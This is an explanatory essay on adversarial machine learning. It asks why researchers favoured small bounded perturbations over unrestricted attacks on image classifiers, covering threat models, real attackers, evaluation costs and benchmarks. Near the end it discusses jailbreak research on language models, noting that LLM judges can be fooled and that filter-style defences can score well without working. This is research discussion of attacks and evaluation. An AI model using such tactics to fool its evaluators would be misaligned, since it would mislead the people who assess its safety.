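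The imbalance is greatest in defence. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites 70 papers on robustness to restricted changes. In well over fifty of them, the attacker receives an image from the dataset and may change it only within an lp budget. The paper described other changes that preserve an image's content as largely unexplored. Researchers have since built a benchmark and several defences for such changes, but RobustBench still has no leaderboard for them.

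### Whether real attackers need small changes

Many of those 70 papers presented their work as security research, so Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, asked what real attackers would have to do. They sorted attackers by what each was free to submit and looked for a realistic example of each kind.

| Kind of input | What the attacker must achieve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | People cannot tell the altered image from the one he was given | None found |
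| Content-preserving change | The image he was given keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Non-suspicious input | The input looks genuine to people | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | The input carries a certain kind of content | Sending spam |
| Unconstrained input | Only the model's answer matters | Unlocking a stolen phone |

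Of the kinds of image change an attacker might make, an lp budget comes closest to describing one that people can't distinguish from the original. This is the only kind for which "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports no convincing example. Attackers often benefit from being hard to notice, because they can deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one. For example, people watching a pirated boxing match will accept an obviously altered picture if they can still enjoy the fight.

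The most common example in defence papers was a self-driving car misreading a stop sign with tiny alterations. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the car has to cope with damaged and missing signs anyway, and that someone who wanted to cause a crash would not need to be subtle.

They also proposed a simple check on any security claim, called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 95.2% undefended and 87.3% defended, so an attacker submitting random test images would need about 21 tries on average against the undefended network, but only about 8 against the defended one.

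Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, were already doing something similar for fun. They fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without any expertise in machine learning.

Gilmer and colleagues then tested how well robustness to bounded attacks carries over to larger changes. They used the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its l∞ budget of 0.3. When an attack could change anything except the digit and a narrow margin around it, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Another attack, which needed no access to the network's weights, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error within six tries.

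Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the trade-off with clean accuracy. In a passage under his own name, he argued that security depends less on how many errors a model makes than on whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A defence that lowers clean accuracy may therefore be worthwhile if attacks are common enough. In one comparison he cited, the defended model gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for every point it lost on clean images, so it was the better choice only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs.

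Later evidence about real attackers mostly supports the wider criticism. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) present three real-world case studies and review recent papers from leading security conferences. They report that real attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial machine learning. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites them for the more specific point that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using gradients to avoid detection.

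The survey by Wang, Sun and colleagues supports this, although that was not its purpose. All six notable attack incidents it lists between 2019 and 2022 were demonstrations by researchers.

The lack of recorded attacks does not prove that none happened. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that when a model behaves strangely, its operators may be unable to tell whether the cause is an attack or an unfamiliar input. Many organisations may also not be looking for attacks. Anderson cites a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government bodies said they were not equipped to protect their machine-learning models.

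This evidence also weakens the case for studying most unrestricted attacks. Diffusion attacks are not simple tactics, because they need gradients and long runs of denoising. Rotating a photograph or taking a new one is much closer to what Apruzzese and colleagues describe. Their evidence is a good reason to study simple unrestricted changes, but not the elaborate attacks that researchers have concentrated on since 2023.

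Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues write in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that academics often study a model in isolation, whereas in practice it is part of a larger system. Studies of bounded and unrestricted attacks on a classifier alone share this weakness, so the needs of security teams seem to have had little influence on which kind of attack researchers chose.

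### Reasons on record

Convenience is the best-documented reason. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy treated bounded adversarial examples in their 2014 paper as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would extend to other problems. Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, so this account is close to first-hand.

A program can check a bounded attack just by subtracting one image from the other, whereas an unrestricted attack needs human judges. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack. Paying fifty people £9 an hour for 18 minutes each accounts for £135 of that, and the rest includes payments to people who fail the checks.

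That is a small sum for a research project, so the fee alone is unlikely to have put many researchers off. Designing the study is probably a greater obstacle. Fazlija and colleagues describe adapting the existing guidelines as tedious and challenging, and the analysis requires statistics that many computer-vision researchers rarely use. The team published its software and instructions partly to remove this obstacle.

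Human checking is affordable for testing an attack but not for adversarial training. Suppose a defender makes one adversarial image from each of 50,000 training photographs in each of 100 passes through the data, for a total of five million images. A SCOOTER rater earns £2.70 for judging 106 images, so one human judgement per image would cost roughly £127,000. Training would also have to pause for the ratings before each update to the network. These obstacles may be one reason why defences lag so far behind attacks.

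A program can quickly confirm that an image is within the budget, but proving that no image within the budget fools the network is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Even evaluations of robustness to bounded attacks have therefore often been wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes attacks that got around seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year.

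A fixed budget also gives researchers the same problem to work on. They can compare defences directly, use projected gradient descent as a shared attack, and prove guarantees about a precisely defined set of images. Gilmer and colleagues took the number of papers on lp robustness as evidence that measurable rules encourage follow-up research. The forum post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* speculates that bounded attacks are popular because they fit into one short equation and require no knowledge of the subject matter, and because the papers are fun to read.

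An attack can have fixed rules without a pixel budget. A 30° limit on rotation is as precise as a pixel budget of 8/255, and Engstrom and colleagues could search their range of rotations and shifts more thoroughly than anyone can search an lp budget. Li and colleagues later proved robustness guarantees for rotations. The need for common rules therefore explains the lack of research on generated and edited images better than it explains why rotations and warps received less attention than noise.

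Another reason some researchers give for concentrating on bounded attacks is that nobody has solved the bounded problem yet. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, say that robustness to small changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that researchers who cannot make progress on carefully defined problems have little hope with vaguer ones. A model that withstands every change that preserves meaning must also withstand faint noise, so bounded robustness is necessary but not sufficient for the larger goal.

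Robustness to bounded attacks does not have to come first just because it is necessary. Withstanding ordinary rotations is equally necessary, and Gilmer and colleagues say the same of simple, random changes that preserve an image's content. They recommended starting with these random changes because researchers can measure accuracy on them without finding the worst case, which avoids the cycle in which one paper proposes a defence and the next breaks it. They also observed that the best bounded defences directly optimise the bounded measure, and that the resulting robustness does not seem to extend to other attacks. Kang and colleagues later found that training against larger l∞ noise could reduce robustness to other changes. Progress on bounded attacks may therefore help less with unrestricted ones than supporters of bounded research hope.

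The strongest defence of studying bounded attacks is scientific and has little to do with security. Szegedy and colleagues first reported them as a surprising property of neural networks, not as a threat. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues for continuing to study them partly because a network may outperform people on ordinary images yet do no better than random guessing after a small change. This suggests that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and it makes robustness a measure of progress separate from accuracy. Goodfellow, in a footnote to the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, likewise defended work on small changes as basic research if it reveals something about how deep networks work or fail.

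Rotations and colour changes also reveal differences between networks and people, but small changes have an advantage as a scientific tool. If a network misclassifies a recoloured apple, the new colour may be a legitimate reason for its answer, but there is no such reason when the photograph looks the same as before. Gilmer and colleagues were happy for this research to continue as a contribution to machine learning, provided that researchers stopped presenting it as security work. Rando and colleagues similarly want papers to state whether their aim is to investigate a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding.

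### Reasons that have to be inferred

Benchmarks probably reinforced the preference for bounded attacks. Gilmer and colleagues found that accuracy within an lp budget was the standard measure in defence papers, and sometimes the only one. Researchers can compare a new bounded defence with dozens of others on RobustBench, but there is no equally established benchmark for defences against recolouring. Google's stalled contest might have provided one. The 2021 competition invited large changes, but the winning team still used bounded noise.

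This evidence is still circumstantial. Researchers' interests also shape benchmarks, and RobustBench may use lp budgets because most defences already did. ImageNet-UA has not become a standard test, even though its code has been public since 2023. To show that benchmarks caused the imbalance, someone would have to find out how researchers choose their projects, for example by asking them.

Another possible reason is that complete robustness to unrestricted attacks may amount to solving image recognition. In the notation of Song and colleagues, a model has no unrestricted adversarial examples only if its label f(x) always matches people's label o(x):

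f(x) = o(x) for every realistic image x

A model that meets this condition labels every realistic image as people would, which is a reasonable definition of perfect recognition. Bounded robustness is a much weaker requirement, because it covers only images close to those in a dataset.

Gilmer and colleagues come close to making this argument. They write that for many problems, a sufficiently powerful attacker can find adversarial examples whenever the error rate is above zero. In an artificial dataset that some of them had studied earlier, an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. A defender who expects to fail in this way might well prefer to work on a smaller problem, such as bounded attacks.

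However, a defence can be useful without being perfect, and researchers have worked for years on bounded robustness without perfecting it either. Google's bird-or-bicycle task was also a more manageable version of the goal. The argument does fit the uneven pattern of research, because an impossibly high standard discourages defenders but leaves attackers plenty of errors to find. It doesn't explain why attackers also preferred small perturbation budgets for so long.

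Rando and colleagues report that adversarial research has shifted from image classifiers towards language models and other generative models. This shift came too late to explain why researchers preferred bounded attacks in the 2010s. It may help to explain why so few have worked on unrestricted defences for images since, although this is an inference. Some researchers still work on images and have steadily produced diffusion attacks.

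Researchers who try to make language models produce harmful text have largely abandoned perturbation budgets and almost always let the attacker submit any input. Rando and colleagues attribute this difference from image research to what counts as a failure. An image classifier's correct answer depends on its input, so an attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog has not shown that the classifier failed. Researchers adopted lp norms to rule out such changes. A language model should never give instructions for building a bomb, whatever the input, so the attacker has no original meaning to preserve.

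Removing the budget has made results harder to judge. Researchers often use another language model to check whether an answer is harmful, and many such judges label any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly without being effective. Rando and colleagues therefore recommend narrower, formal problems, modelled on lp robustness, for work that aims at scientific understanding. They also present the opposing view, that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real security.

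An unrestricted attack on an image classifier is fairly easy to define, because a few people can give the right label for most everyday objects. As early as 2018, Gilmer and colleagues suggested formalizing the problem by agreeing on several families of changes that preserve meaning and keeping some out of training for testing. Kaufmann and colleagues later built ImageNet-UA on much the same plan, though without generative attacks.
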